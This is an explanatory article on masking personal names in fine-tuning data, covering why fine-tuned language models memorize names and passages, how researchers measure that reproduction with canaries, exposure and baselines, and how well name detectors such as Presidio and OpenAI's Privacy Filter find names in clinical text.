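# Masking personal names in fine-tuning data to reduce reproduction of training text by language models

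## Why fine-tuned models repeat names and passages

Masking personal names means removing or replacing the names in a text before a language model trains on it. A hospital or a company might do this when it adapts a general model to its own letters and records, because the model can later output pieces of what it trained on. Here is an invented line from a clinic's letter:

> The rash on the left hand had spread by March, so we saw Ms Ostrivander again.

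The clinic could replace the name with a placeholder, as in "we saw Ms [NAME] again", or with a surrogate, which is a realistic invented name, as in "we saw Ms Keller again". Both versions keep the rash, the hand and the month, so the model still trains on those details.

### What training does with a name

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. "Hand" is usually one token, while "Ostrivander" would take several. Given the tokens so far (the context), the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) calculates the probability of a longer stretch by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens, so a single improbable token makes the whole stretch improbable.

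In training, the text already contains the right next token, and the loss at that position is

$$-\log p(\text{token} \mid \text{context}).$$

Training averages this over all positions, and an optimizer shifts the model's weights a little in the direction that lowers the average. With logarithms to base 2 the loss comes out in bits: a token with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 costs 2, one with probability 1/1024 costs 10. (Training code normally uses natural logarithms, which only changes the unit.)

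Fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining. The model has already trained on a huge amount of general text, and it now trains on a much smaller set, usually several times over. Each pass over the set is called an epoch.

If the model gives "hand" a probability of 1/4 after "The rash on the left" in the clinic's letter, its loss on that word is 2 bits. The U.S. Census Bureau's table of *Frequently Occurring Surnames from the 2010 Census* lists 2,442,977 people called Smith, in a population of about 309 million. Someone who knew the frequency of every American surname, and nothing else about the patient, would give Smith a probability of about 1 in 126, which is a loss of 7 bits. The loss for a surname that only one person has would be 28 bits, as much as for fourteen words like "hand".

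Most surnames are rare, but few people have one of these rare names. The U.S. Census Bureau counted about 6.3 million surnames in 2010, 62 percent of which were reported only once (*Hispanic Surnames Rise in Popularity*, 2017). Roughly four million people, a bit over one percent of the population, therefore had a surname reported only once, and some of those names are variants of more frequent ones. But even a common surname like Smith adds several times as much to the training loss as "hand" does.

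Every other letter that mentions a hand, a knee or a rash can help training lower the loss on "hand", but no other letter helps with "Ostrivander". If there are 5,000 letters with one surname each, learning that this surname appears somewhere in the clinic's letters cuts the loss from 28 bits to about 12. The model can remove the remaining 12 bits only by storing a link between this name and its context, the rash that had spread by March.

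In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this reasoning with numbers instead of names. They trained small models on synthetic job applicant files to output each applicant's "portal number", which was determined by six details in the file and an unstated rule. When the rule was easy, the models learned it within a few epochs and memorized almost no individual numbers. When it was too hard to learn, the models could lower the loss only by linking each number to the applicant's name and ID, and they memorized more numbers.

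*Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that hides a surprising token, such as a character's name, in a passage from a book and checks whether the model can fill it in. A correct answer is good evidence that the model has memorized the passage, because little else would lead it to that token.

### Memorization is a comparison

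A fall in loss is not yet memorization, since fine-tuning also lowers the loss on "hand". What counts is the part of the fall that depends on having seen the particular string. The usual formal version is counterfactual memorization, which *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates from earlier work:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}[L(A(S), x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}[L(A(S'), x)].$$

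Here $A(S)$ is the model that results from training on a subset $S$ of the data, and $L$ is its accuracy on the example $x$. So one trains models on many random subsets, some with the clinic's letter and some without, and compares the two groups. The same comparison works with loss. If the loss on the surname is 28 bits for models trained without the letter and 3 bits for models trained with it, the second group has memorized 25 bits of the surname. The loss on "hand" would hardly differ between the two groups.

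*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a string is memorized only once the model's loss on it falls below the lowest value that loss ever reaches when the string is left out of training. Under this definition, memorization starts later in training.

Extraction means getting a model to output a string by prompting it, and it requires more than a raised probability for that string. According to Cooper and colleagues, a model can memorize a sequence and still not reliably reproduce it under any prompt. With short strings, it is also easy to mistake a guess for memorization. When Cooper and colleagues prompted a 32-billion-parameter model with Wikipedia text, it completed 10-token passages from articles outside its training data about 24 percent as often as passages from articles in its training data.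 Most names are shorter than 10 tokens, so a correct name in the output may be a good guess.

### Repetition, passes and rarity

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how many bits of a random code a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model, stores during fine-tuning. They planted the codes in the training data and trained for three epochs. An eight-digit code carries 26.4 bits, close to the 28 bits of a surname held by only one person. The adapter stored 4.5 bits of a code that appeared once, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times and 23.8 bits of one that appeared sixteen times. The probability of generating the right code was then very roughly 1 in 4 million, 1 in 180 and 1 in 6. A single appearance therefore left a trace, but nobody would recover the code by sampling, while after sixteen appearances a few tries could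 be enough. Names are spelled more regularly than random codes, so these figures are a better guide to how memorization of names grows with repetition than to the exact amounts.

*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) reports the same steep rise. The researchers planted email addresses and phone numbers in the training data between 1 and 50 times, then prompted the models with the text that preceded them. From Llama-3.2-1B they recovered 16.4 percent of the values planted five times, 64.4 percent of those planted ten times and 94.7 percent of those planted twenty times. Recovery from Gemma-3-1B, a model of similar size, stayed near zero through ten copies and reached 61.7 percent only at fifty. To rule out the possibility that some groups of values were easier to recover, they also tested the same fifty values at every repetition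 level on Gemma-2-2B, where recovery rose from zero at one copy to 90 percent at ten. Training ran for three epochs, so a model saw a value thirty times if it was planted ten times.

In real documents, a list of the most frequent names is a poor guide to which names a model will output. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries. On Llama 3.2 1B, a name's frequency in the data explained less than 24 percent of the variation in how often the model output it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorized them only when the learning rate was ten times higher. Szep and colleagues hypothesize that the surrounding text and the name's usefulness for the task matter more than its frequency. These results don't contradict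 the planted-value experiments, which held the surrounding text fixed and varied only the count.

Training for more than one epoch has an effect like duplicating text in the data, except that it repeats every sample. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) give the most detailed epoch-by-epoch account of memorization in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorization for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight open models from the Pythia, Llama and Mistral families, with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters, on public datasets, using at most 5,000 samples and up to eight epochs. After every epoch, they prompted the model with 12, 16 or 20 tokens from a training sample and checked whether its most probable continuation contained the next 20 tokens exactly.

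Memorization rose sharply in the first few epochs, often well before the model reached its best perplexity on held-out text or its best score on the task, the two points where practitioners normally stop training. Without any countermeasure, Pythia 2.8B reproduced an average of 12.2 percent of samples verbatim, Pythia 12B reproduced 21.8 percent and Llama3 70B reproduced 25.7 percent.

Slack and Al Moubayed also found that an n-gram score can help predict memorization. The score is the proportion of four-, five- and six-token runs that the model's continuation shares with the true one, in any order. In the epoch before the model memorized a sample, that sample usually scored clearly higher than samples it never memorized. Stopping training when the average score over the training set passed 20 cut verbatim reproduction by more than half, to 5.5 percent on Pythia 2.8B and 11.6 percent on Llama3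 70B. They call the loss of performance minimal, but it seems larger than that, since task scores ended up 7 to 9 points below the best. Adding a penalty on over-confident n-grams to the training loss reduced memorization further, to an average of 5.45 percent, and narrowed the gap in task scores to about 5 points.

None of this work singles out personal names. Medical text, questions and lists of entities were among the categories the models memorized most, and news and reviews were among the least. Slack and Al Moubayed attribute this to templates, because text that repeats the same forms, as clinic letters often do, gives a model more identical sequences to memorize. The count also lacks a comparison with unseen text, so it may include some stock phrases, though a model is much less likely to match 20 tokens exactly by chance than to match a name.

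The evidence is mixed on whether models are more likely to memorize rare names. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that for a rare fact, a model can often reach a lower loss by predicting a generic continuation than by predicting the true name, and *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that models learn rare tokens much later than frequent ones. But in the pretraining experiment in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), canaries (invented secrets planted for later testing) leaked the most when they were made of rare tokens, and these tended to leak more the longer they were. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022) also found that a 355-million-parameter model memorized nouns, proper nouns and numerals faster than verbs and adjectives.

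The number of showings probably reconciles much of this. In pretraining a rare surname may pass by once in an enormous corpus, and a generic guess is then the cheaper thing to learn. In fine-tuning it comes round again with every epoch. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues caught a version of this when they mixed twenty examples with random, unguessable answers into a training set of 2,000. The models memorized those answers far more than when they trained on the twenty alone. The ordinary examples kept the validation loss improving for several more epochs, and each of those was another pass over the twenty secrets. (Higher learning rates and smaller datasets also increased memorization.)

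### A name, a fact about a person, a passage

"The model leaked training data" can describe quite different events, and masking bears on them differently.

When a fine-tuned model outputs a name that appears in its training data, this alone is weak evidence that it learned the name there, because a model can produce common names without fine-tuning. Szep and colleagues prompted Llama 3.2 1B with the text before each name and counted how often it produced any name from the hospital's data. It did so 1,940 times before fine-tuning on the hospital's letters and 1,604 times after. Fine-tuning did have an effect, since the number of different names rose from 719 to 1,334. If a placeholder replaces every mention of a surname such as Ostrivander, the model cannot learn that surname from the letters.

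It is worse for the patient when a model links her name to a fact about her, giving "Ostrivander" when asked about the rash that had spread by March, or the rash when asked about Ostrivander. This was far rarer in the discharge summaries, where the right name for its context came out once before fine-tuning and once after. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues showed that it can happen. They attached an invented identifier to each of a set of clinical cases, trained models to give the diagnosis, and then asked for the diagnosis from the identifier alone. The models had partly memorized these links, each of which occurred in exactly one training example. Masking directly addresses this kind of leak because it removes the name. Using the same pseudonym at every mention of a person also removes the real name, but it keeps the facts about that person connected under a false one.

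The third event is the reproduction of a whole passage, which Slack and Al Moubayed counted. The name is only a few of the passage's many tokens. After masking, the model still trains on "The rash on the left hand had spread by March, so we saw Ms", with the same loss and the same number of passes, and a reader who knows the patient may recognize her without the surname. Masking could even make reproduction slightly more likely. The probability of a passage is the product of its token probabilities, and the surname was the least probable part. A placeholder that appears in every letter is easy to predict, so the masked sentence, including the placeholder, can start out more probable than the original.

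## How reproduction of names and passages is measured

Researchers usually test whether a model reproduces its training data by prompting it with the text just before a passage and comparing its output with the real continuation. This works well for long passages but can overstate memorization of names, which a model can often guess. If the names were masked in training, the test can instead understate memorization, because the output won't match the original even if the model has memorized everything except the names.

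### Prompting with the true preceding text

Researchers give a model the first part of a training passage (the prefix) and record whether its continuation matches the rest (the suffix). Most studies use greedy decoding, in which the program takes the most probable token at every step, so the same prefix always gives the same result. Slack and Al Moubayed counted verbatim reproduction in this way.

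In ordinary use, programs usually draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a model can output a passage that greedy decoding misses. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) report in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* that Llama 1 13B had a 0.1431 probability, or about one in seven, of continuing one prefix from *The Great Gatsby* with the novel's exact text. The greedy continuation was slightly different, so a greedy test would have recorded no reproduction.

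Nobody has to sample the model to get such a probability. The tester runs the whole passage through the model once and multiplies the probabilities of its true tokens:

$$p = \prod_{t} P(s_t \mid \text{prefix}, s_{<t}).$$

If a model produces the suffix with probability $p$ in one attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. A 95 percent chance takes 20 attempts at $p = 0.1431$ and about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts at $p = 10^{-21}$.

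A model can give a passage a probability that is far too high for coincidence but still far too low for anyone to see the passage in its output. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues therefore call a passage extractably memorized only if its probability is higher than that of comparable text outside the training data and the model almost certainly outputs it within a realistic number of attempts. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* by the first condition alone, and 12.3 percent of the book was extractable verbatim within 100,000 attempts per passage. The second figure matters most for a clinic that only lets people query its model. If the clinic shares the weights, the first figure matters too, because anyone with the weights can directly compute the probability of a suspected name.

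### The probability of a name

For a short secret, researchers often report the result of this calculation as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. In *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) planted 100 invented patient records as canaries, each ending in a made-up medicine such as "Mabsartinib", and measured the perplexity of the medicine's name in two ways. For verbatim perplexity, the prompt was the record up to the medicine. For semantic perplexity, the prompt was a question about which medicine the named patient took, with the medicine's first letter as a hint. Lower perplexity means more leakage in both cases. On Qwen3.5-4B-Base, the two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.84.

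Perplexity is an average per token, so the chance that a model outputs a name also depends on the name's length. A model outputs a two-token surname with a perplexity of 10 about once in 100 attempts, and a four-token surname with the same perplexity about once in 10,000.

The question format is closer to what a patient would worry about, since it tests the link between a person and a fact. But if, after masking, the model has never trained on the name in the question, a high perplexity means only that nobody can reach the fact through the name. The model may still output the fact when someone prompts it with the surrounding text.

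### Exposure

A model can partly memorize a secret and still assign it a low probability, as with the random codes that Tan, Du and Feng planted. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced exposure, a measure that detects such partial memorization by comparing the secret's probability with those of similar candidates that were not in the training data.

Suppose the clinic plants the invented sentence "we saw Ms Ostrivander again" in its letters and fine-tunes a model. It then writes 100 variants with other surnames drawn from the same list, computes the probability of all 101 sentences and sorts them from most to least probable. The exposure of the planted sentence is

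$$\text{Exp} = \log_2(101) - \log_2(\text{rank}).$$

The planted sentence has an exposure of 6.66 bits if it ranks first. Exposure falls by one bit each time the rank doubles, so it is 5.66 bits for second place and 3.34 for tenth. It is 0.99 bits for the middle place, 51st, and 0 for the last.

A model that has memorized nothing ranks the canary sentence at random, so the typical exposure is about 1 bit, not 0. About one canary in 101 will rank first by chance, which gives an exposure of 6.66 bits. A single canary with that exposure is therefore decent evidence of memorization, but testers normally plant dozens and report the median.

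The highest possible exposure depends on the number of candidates. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, planted four-digit codes and compared each with all 10,000 possibilities, for a maximum of 13.29 bits. They also planted longer codes with $2^{43}$ possible values and compared each with 19,999 random alternatives. A code that ranks first among these has an exposure of 14.29 bits, though ranking it against every possible value could give up to 43. An exposure of 6 bits is thus nearly the maximum in the clinic's test but less than half the maximum in either of theirs. Carlini and colleagues avoid this limit by fitting a curve to the variants' scores and estimating how rarely a variant would score as well as the secret. The estimate has no upper limit, so it can distinguish a secret that barely ranks first from one that scores far better than the variants.

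A model may not output a secret even when the secret has high exposure. When Carlini and colleagues planted "The random number is 281265017" in a small model's training data, the number ranked first among a billion candidates. Yet the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, so greedy decoding would have got the first digit wrong. They also planted a canary 10,000 times in the training data of Smart Compose, Google's sentence completion system for email. It reached an exposure of about 10 bits, which puts it in the top thousandth of candidates, but their extraction method still could not have recovered it. Schwarzschild and colleagues report exact recovery separately for this reason.

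The score also depends on the rest of the training data, which makes it hard to carry over from canaries to real patients. When Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on bank customers' questions, canaries planted four times had a median exposure of 3.36 bits if every canary appeared four times. If the data also contained canaries with more copies, the median for the same number of appearances rose to the ceiling of 13.29. In another experiment, on Qwen3-1.7B, moving eight copies from the first fifth of training to the last fifth raised the median from 3.26 to 6.80 bits. (Canary results also depend on whether the code was visible in the prompt during training.)

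Some names are more probable than others even before fine-tuning, unlike random digits, which are nearly equally probable. A model that had never trained on the clinic's letters would still give Smith a much higher probability than any of 100 rare surnames. To account for this, the tester can draw the secret and the variants at random from one list, as in the example above, or choose variants about as common as the secret. With real patients' names, it also makes sense to compute the exposure before fine-tuning as well as after, to see how much it has risen.

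### Counting training names in free generation

These tests all start from a known passage or secret, but another method is to have the model generate a large amount of text, run a name finder over it and count the names that also occur in the training data. Diera, Lell and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization of Named Entities in Fine-tuned BERT Models*, did this with BERT, an older model built mainly to classify text and fill in gaps. They fine-tuned it to classify emails and blog posts, then generated text from it and looked for named entities, which include organizations and places as well as people. The rate of memorized entities was below 10 percent on both datasets, and the fine-tuned models output no more of them than a BERT model without fine-tuning. These results are weak evidence about a current model fine-tuned to write clinic letters, because BERT writes poorly and was fine-tuned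 to classify text rather than continue it.

Counts of training-data names in a model's output need a comparison, because they rise with the amount of text generated and with the number of common names in the data. A hit can also be the right name in a completely wrong context. In Szep and colleagues' hospital data, the total number of hits even fell after fine-tuning.

Even a large sample of model output may contain few real records. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted multilingual models with general requests for a list of email addresses or phone numbers, and generated 20,000 continuations for each language and type of data. The largest model, mGPT3-13B, produced 140 real email addresses, a true positive rate of 0.29 percent, and the output included generic addresses beginning with "info" or "service".

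### What an untuned model can already guess

In *KnowledgeSG*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024) give the clearest example of why measuring leakage requires a baseline. They hid all personal names in a training text, picked one as the target and had the model choose it from 64 names in the dataset. Random guessing would be right 1.56 percent of the time. Llama2-7B was right 40.23 percent of the time without fine-tuning and 43.73 percent after fine-tuning on the private data, a difference of only 3.5 percentage points.

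Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4 generate hundreds of unusual names, such as Anastasija and Melangell, and replaced the original names with them before training.

| Names in the training data | Untuned model | Fine-tuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 40.23% | 43.73% | 3.50 points |
| Unusual substitutes | 1.89% | 96.23% | 94.34 points |

Many of the original names were common or famous (Wang and colleagues mention John and Trump), and a model can often tell from the context which of these fits. Context doesn't help it with Melangell, so the untuned model does little better than random guessing, as the first column shows.

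The rise in the second column is stranger. Wang and colleagues attribute the 96.23 percent to fine-tuning on private data, but the model had also trained on private data before the swap, and it did worse then even though the original names were easier to guess. This is probably because a common name like John is plausible in many sentences, so the model can rank it above the right answer even after fine-tuning has made the right answer much more probable. When all 64 names are improbable, a moderate rise in probability is enough to put the right one first. Training also raises a name's probability less when the model already predicts that name fairly well.

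The 3.5-point difference is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning on common names is safe. The raw rate of 43.73 percent exaggerated the leak, but the small gap to the baseline may well understate it. The test is also multiple choice, and picking a name from a list of 64 is much easier than writing it unprompted.

An untuned baseline also shows whether some planted text was harder to predict before fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues used different made-up medicines for each number of copies, and the ones planted 32 times happened to be harder to predict even for the untuned model. Without the baseline, this difference would have looked like weaker memorization.

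### Cues in the prompt

A model can also get personal information right because the prompt gives most of it away. Given the name Petra Ostrivander, anybody might guess that her email address contains "ostrivander". Luo and colleagues measure this with the longest run of characters that the prompt $p$ and the target $s$ share, as a fraction of the target's length:

$$c(s,p) = \frac{\text{length of the longest common substring of } s \text{ and } p}{\text{length of } s}.$$

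If the target is "ostrivander@example.org", the prompt already contains 11 of its 23 characters, so the overlap is 0.48. They call a correct completion cue-resistant memorization only when the overlap is low.

On their data, this removed nearly all the apparent leakage. Prompted with the 100 tokens before each email address, mGPT3-13B completed 1.08 percent of the addresses correctly. The average overlap was 0.90 for the addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. It completed almost none of the addresses with an overlap below 0.5. The phone numbers that the models completed correctly often followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When the prompt had a strong cue, the models could also complete addresses that were not in their training data.

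Luo and colleagues conclude that cues explain previously reported leaks of personal information better than memorization does. That seems right for the pretrained models they tested, but it does not apply to fine-tuning, which they did not study. Noor and colleagues recovered many more of the same fifty planted values after adding copies, and cues cannot explain the increase because only the number of copies changed.

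A prompt is most likely to give away a name by mentioning it earlier. If a clinic letter opens with "Dear Ms Ostrivander" and the prompt includes that line, the model can simply copy the name a few sentences later. Testers should leave out prompts that contain the name, including those where it appears in an email address, or report them separately.

### A baseline for passages

To measure reproduction of passages, Cooper and colleagues compared 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in OLMo 2 32B's training data with a baseline of 5,000 from articles dated after its training cutoff. Completions of 10 tokens gave many false positives. With 50-token completions, the model reproduced 0.74 percent of the training passages, and the false positive rate was 0.04 percent. That 0.04 percent came from a single passage whose text turned out to be in the training data.

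The comparison also gives a threshold for probabilities. A tester who accepts one false positive in a thousand computes the probability of each of the 5,000 unseen passages and uses the fifth highest as the threshold. Any training passage with a higher probability counts as memorized. This works only if the training passages and unseen passages are alike in source, format and length.

Someone who fine-tunes a model can use both kinds of baseline, which catch different errors. Running the untuned model on the same letters shows which names and phrases it could already guess. Running the fine-tuned model on letters that the clinic held back shows what it has learned about the clinic's letters in general, such as the standard opening or the name of the doctor who signs them all. The model can guess that doctor's name correctly without having memorized any particular letter.

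### Shared runs, n-grams and near misses

When a model writes freely, there is no single true continuation to compare with, so the tester searches the whole training set for pieces of the output. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) describes two scores for this. The first, n-gram overlap, is the share of n-grams (runs of n tokens) in the output that also occur in the training data. The second finds, for each position in the output, the longest run of tokens ending there that also occurs in the training data.

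Their small example uses letters as tokens, with "hello" and "world" as the training data and "lloyd" as the output. Only one of the output's three three-letter runs, "llo", occurs in the data, so the overlap is one third. The longest matching runs ending at each letter of the output have lengths 1, 2, 3, 0 and 1, so the maximum is 3 and the mean is 1.4.

People also repeat existing phrases, so Merrill and colleagues ran the same search on human text written after the training data was collected. The mean was 4.74 tokens and the longest run was 66, compared with 6.19 and 376 for text from the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. Many of the copied runs were software licenses and standard code. In clinic letters, they would probably be letterheads and consent wording. Lowering the temperature to 0.5, which favors more probable tokens, raised Pythia's mean from 6.19 to 14.22, so two models are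 comparable only at the same sampling settings.

Under both scores, a match ends at the first changed word. A near-verbatim test allows a few differences, usually counted in one of two ways. Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. In the *Great Gatsby* example, two slightly different continuations had probabilities of 0.1477 and 0.0671. Adding the probability of the exact continuation gives at least a 36 percent chance that the model would write that passage nearly word for word.

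A passage has far too many near matches to check them all, and a reliable estimate by sampling can take about 100,000 attempts per passage. Cooper and colleagues instead keep the 20 most probable partial continuations after each token and, at the end, add up the probabilities of those close enough to the true text. The sum is a lower bound on the probability of a near match, and computing it takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. On Wikipedia text, this method raised the share of passages counted as extractable from OLMo 2 32B from 1.42 to 2.57 percent.

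### Comparing passages after masking

Here is an invented passage of 40 tokens, counting each word and punctuation mark as one:

> The rash on the left hand had spread by March, so we saw Ms Ostrivander again. She had stopped the ointment after a week because it stung, and Dr Vellacott has given her a milder one.

The clinic replaces the two surnames with the placeholder [NAME] and fine-tunes a model, which later outputs the masked passage in full, copying 38 of the original's 40 tokens. The result of comparing this output with the original letter depends heavily on whether the tester first normalizes the names by replacing every name and placeholder in both texts with the same tag.

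| Measure | Original against output | Both normalized |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match of the passage | No | Yes |
| Shared 4-token runs | 29 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Shared 10-token runs | 13 of 31 | 31 of 31 |
| Shared 20-token runs | 0 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Longest shared run | 16 tokens | 40 tokens |

The model has reproduced everything except the names, but without normalization, a test that looks for 20 identical tokens finds nothing, so masking seems to have stopped verbatim reproduction completely. A near-verbatim test would catch this passage, because the two texts differ in only two tokens. But real tokenizers split rare surnames into pieces. If each surname took four tokens and the placeholder one, the Levenshtein distance would be eight, and a test that allows five edits would miss the passage.

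Normalization can also exaggerate copying. A list of ten patients becomes ten identical tags separated by commas, which would match any other list of ten. The longest run without any name or tag is therefore worth reporting too. In the example, this run has 16 tokens, from "again" to "Dr", and masking cannot change it as long as the model copies the surrounding words.

A model trained on a passage containing "Ms [NAME]" was not trained on the version with "Ms Ostrivander", so a prompt prefix with her real name may trigger less copying than the masked prefix. Testing both prefixes covers an outsider who knows the original letter and one who knows only how the clinic masks its data.

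If the clinic uses surrogates instead of placeholders, the output might read "Ms Keller", and the tester has to recognize Keller as a name before normalizing it. Each name the name finder misses breaks the shared run again and makes the model look safer than it is.

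## Finding the names, and what the missed ones reveal

Masking begins with a program that is meant to find every personal name in the text. No such program finds them all, so the masked text usually still contains some real names, and the model trains on those. The risk depends on how many names remain and whose they are.

### Lists, taggers and language models

The simplest method compares the text with a list of names and a set of patterns. A pattern is a rule about form, such as "a capitalized word after Ms, Mr or Dr". This pattern would catch Ostrivander in "we saw Ms Ostrivander again" but not in "Ostrivander called about the ointment". A list catches both if the surname is on it. The clinic's patient register is a good list, though it won't include the neighbour who drove a patient to her appointment. Patterns work much better on email addresses and phone numbers than on names, because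 those have a regular form.

Named-entity recognition uses a trained model (a tagger) to label each token as part of a name or not, so it can find names that aren't on any list. Microsoft's Presidio, a widely used open-source tool, combines patterns with such a tagger. According to *Redacting Personal Data* (2026), the tagger needs more computing time and takes a few seconds to load.

OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a recent tagger that anyone can download and run on a laptop, marks eight kinds of personal information (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, 2026). For every token, it computes a score for each of 33 labels. One label means ordinary text. Each kind of information has four labels, for the beginning, inside and end of a marked stretch and for a stretch of a single token. In each layer, the model can use the 128 tokens on either side, so words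 both before and after a name help to identify it.

The program scores whole sequences of labels and picks the best one in which every label for the start of a name has a matching label for the end. If it picked the best label for each token separately, it might mark "Ost" and "riv" as parts of a name and leave "ander" in the letter. The user can also change how readily the program starts and continues a marked stretch. If it does so more readily, it catches more names but also removes more ordinary words.

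A general language model can do the same job by listing the names in a text, and a program then searches for them. Luo and colleagues used Qwen3-30B this way for languages without a reliable tagger. The model can also rewrite the whole text with the names replaced, as in Dorémus, Russon and colleagues (2025), *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification*. Prompting alone gave them no useful results, so they fine-tuned three open models on 6,097 annotated notes from a French emergency department. Rewriting can accidentally change other parts of the text, but here it hardly did. The output stayed above 0.986 on BLEU, which scores shared runs of up to four words from 0 to 1.

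These methods can also be combined. Szep and colleagues looked for the names in their discharge summaries using patterns, then a language model, then manual checks.

### Recall, precision and their denominators

Two figures describe a detector's errors:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}.$$

$TP$ is the number of names the detector finds, $FN$ the number it misses and $FP$ the number of other words it marks by mistake. Low recall leaves real names in the training data, while low precision removes words like "March" or the name of a drug. Many studies report only F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which doesn't show how many names were missed, the error that matters more for privacy.

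Dorémus and colleagues tested their models on 3,000 randomly chosen notes. Only 935 of these contained any identifying information, and they contained 555 names in all. The best model, based on Mistral 7B, left a name in four notes. Four in 3,000 sounds like one in 750, but the reported note-level recall of 0.9915 implies that only about 470 notes had a name in them, so the model failed on roughly one in 118. Counted by name, it found 551 of 555, or 99.3 percent. (Dorémus and colleagues also give 99.8 percent, which doesn't fit four missed names.)

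This is a very good result, but with only four errors, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.8 percent. The researchers also chose the training epoch by looking at the test notes, which makes the figure look slightly better than it should. The result is also specific to one model. When a note counted as a success only if every identifier was removed, Mistral 7B had a recall of 0.93, compared with 0.69 for Llama 2 7B and 0.64 for the larger Mixtral 8×7B, all trained on the same notes.

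Human annotators also miss names. Two experts independently annotated each test note, and a third settled their disagreements. The models still found three names that the experts had all overlooked, nearly as many as Mistral 7B missed.

On a synthetic multilingual benchmark, the Privacy Filter found 98.1 percent of the tokens that belonged to personal information of any kind. This count gives partial credit for marking two pieces of a three-piece surname. For names in particular, de Bourcy and colleagues report a test on short invented English sentences, with or without a clue that a name was coming:

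| Position of the clue | Recall for names | Precision for names |
|---|---|---|
| Before the name | 99.4% | 91.2% |
| After the name | 95.5% | 79.3% |
| No clue | 88.5% | 78.2% |

Each row comes from about 1,200 sentences, but these cover all eight kinds of information, so the number of names is much smaller. The drop is still large. A formal letter has many more clues like "Dear Ms" than a nurse's hurried note.

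Detectors also do worse on text unlike their training data. In *Measuring the gap*, Cornelius and Rinaldi (2026) trained small taggers on 20,000 synthetic documents. The taggers' average F1 for names was 0.989 on other documents from the same source, 0.644 on real clinical notes and 0.228 on legal text. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tested the Privacy Filter on outside benchmarks, where its F1 for names ranged from 0.39 on English customer support messages to 0.80 on financial documents.

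Some of these scores are low because of how the benchmark is labeled. On a set of synthetic medical questions, Uppala measured a precision of only 32 percent, but that benchmark labels only the person asking, so correctly marking the name of that person's doctor counts as an error. The recall of 82 percent is more worrying, although some of the misses are unusual account numbers. GPT-4o, prompted to list all personal information, had a recall of 95 percent on the same questions.

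Training the detector on local examples can help a great deal. De Bourcy and colleagues raised the filter's recall from 79.5 to 96.0 percent using a tenth of the training data from that benchmark. Uppala gained much less by fine-tuning a different tagger on the medical questions, so a large improvement isn't guaranteed. The clinic needs to check a fairly large sample of its own letters by hand, because finding no misses among 300 names shows only that the miss rate is probably below 1 percent.

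### The hard cases

Initials and nicknames give a detector little information. "J.D." may be a patient or a law degree, and "Will" and "May" are ordinary words as well as names. De Bourcy and colleagues report that the Privacy Filter tends to miss initials, uncommon names and regional naming conventions. It found 95.8 percent of shortened names like "J. Lin", but the test had only 24 examples, all with context that made the name obvious.

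Any list that requires an exact match will miss a misspelling such as "Ostrivandr". In the emergency department notes, abbreviations and typing errors were a bigger problem for places than for names. Mistral 7B failed to remove a location from 44 notes, of which 15 involved an abbreviation or acronym and two a typing error.

Some surnames are also place names, so "Lancaster" may be a doctor or a town. Confusing the two only produces a wrong label if the clinic masks both, but if it masks only people, every such mistake leaves a name in the data or removes a place. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, tested Presidio on medical and legal conversations with invented personal details. Presidio detected 99 percent of the names but only 53 percent of the locations, and it often labelled clinics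 and law firms as people.

Names inside email addresses are easy to miss because a tagger labels the whole string as an address. If a clinic removes only the text tagged as names, its data may still contain lines like "Dear Ms [NAME], we wrote to petra.ostrivander@example.org", from which anyone can recover the name.

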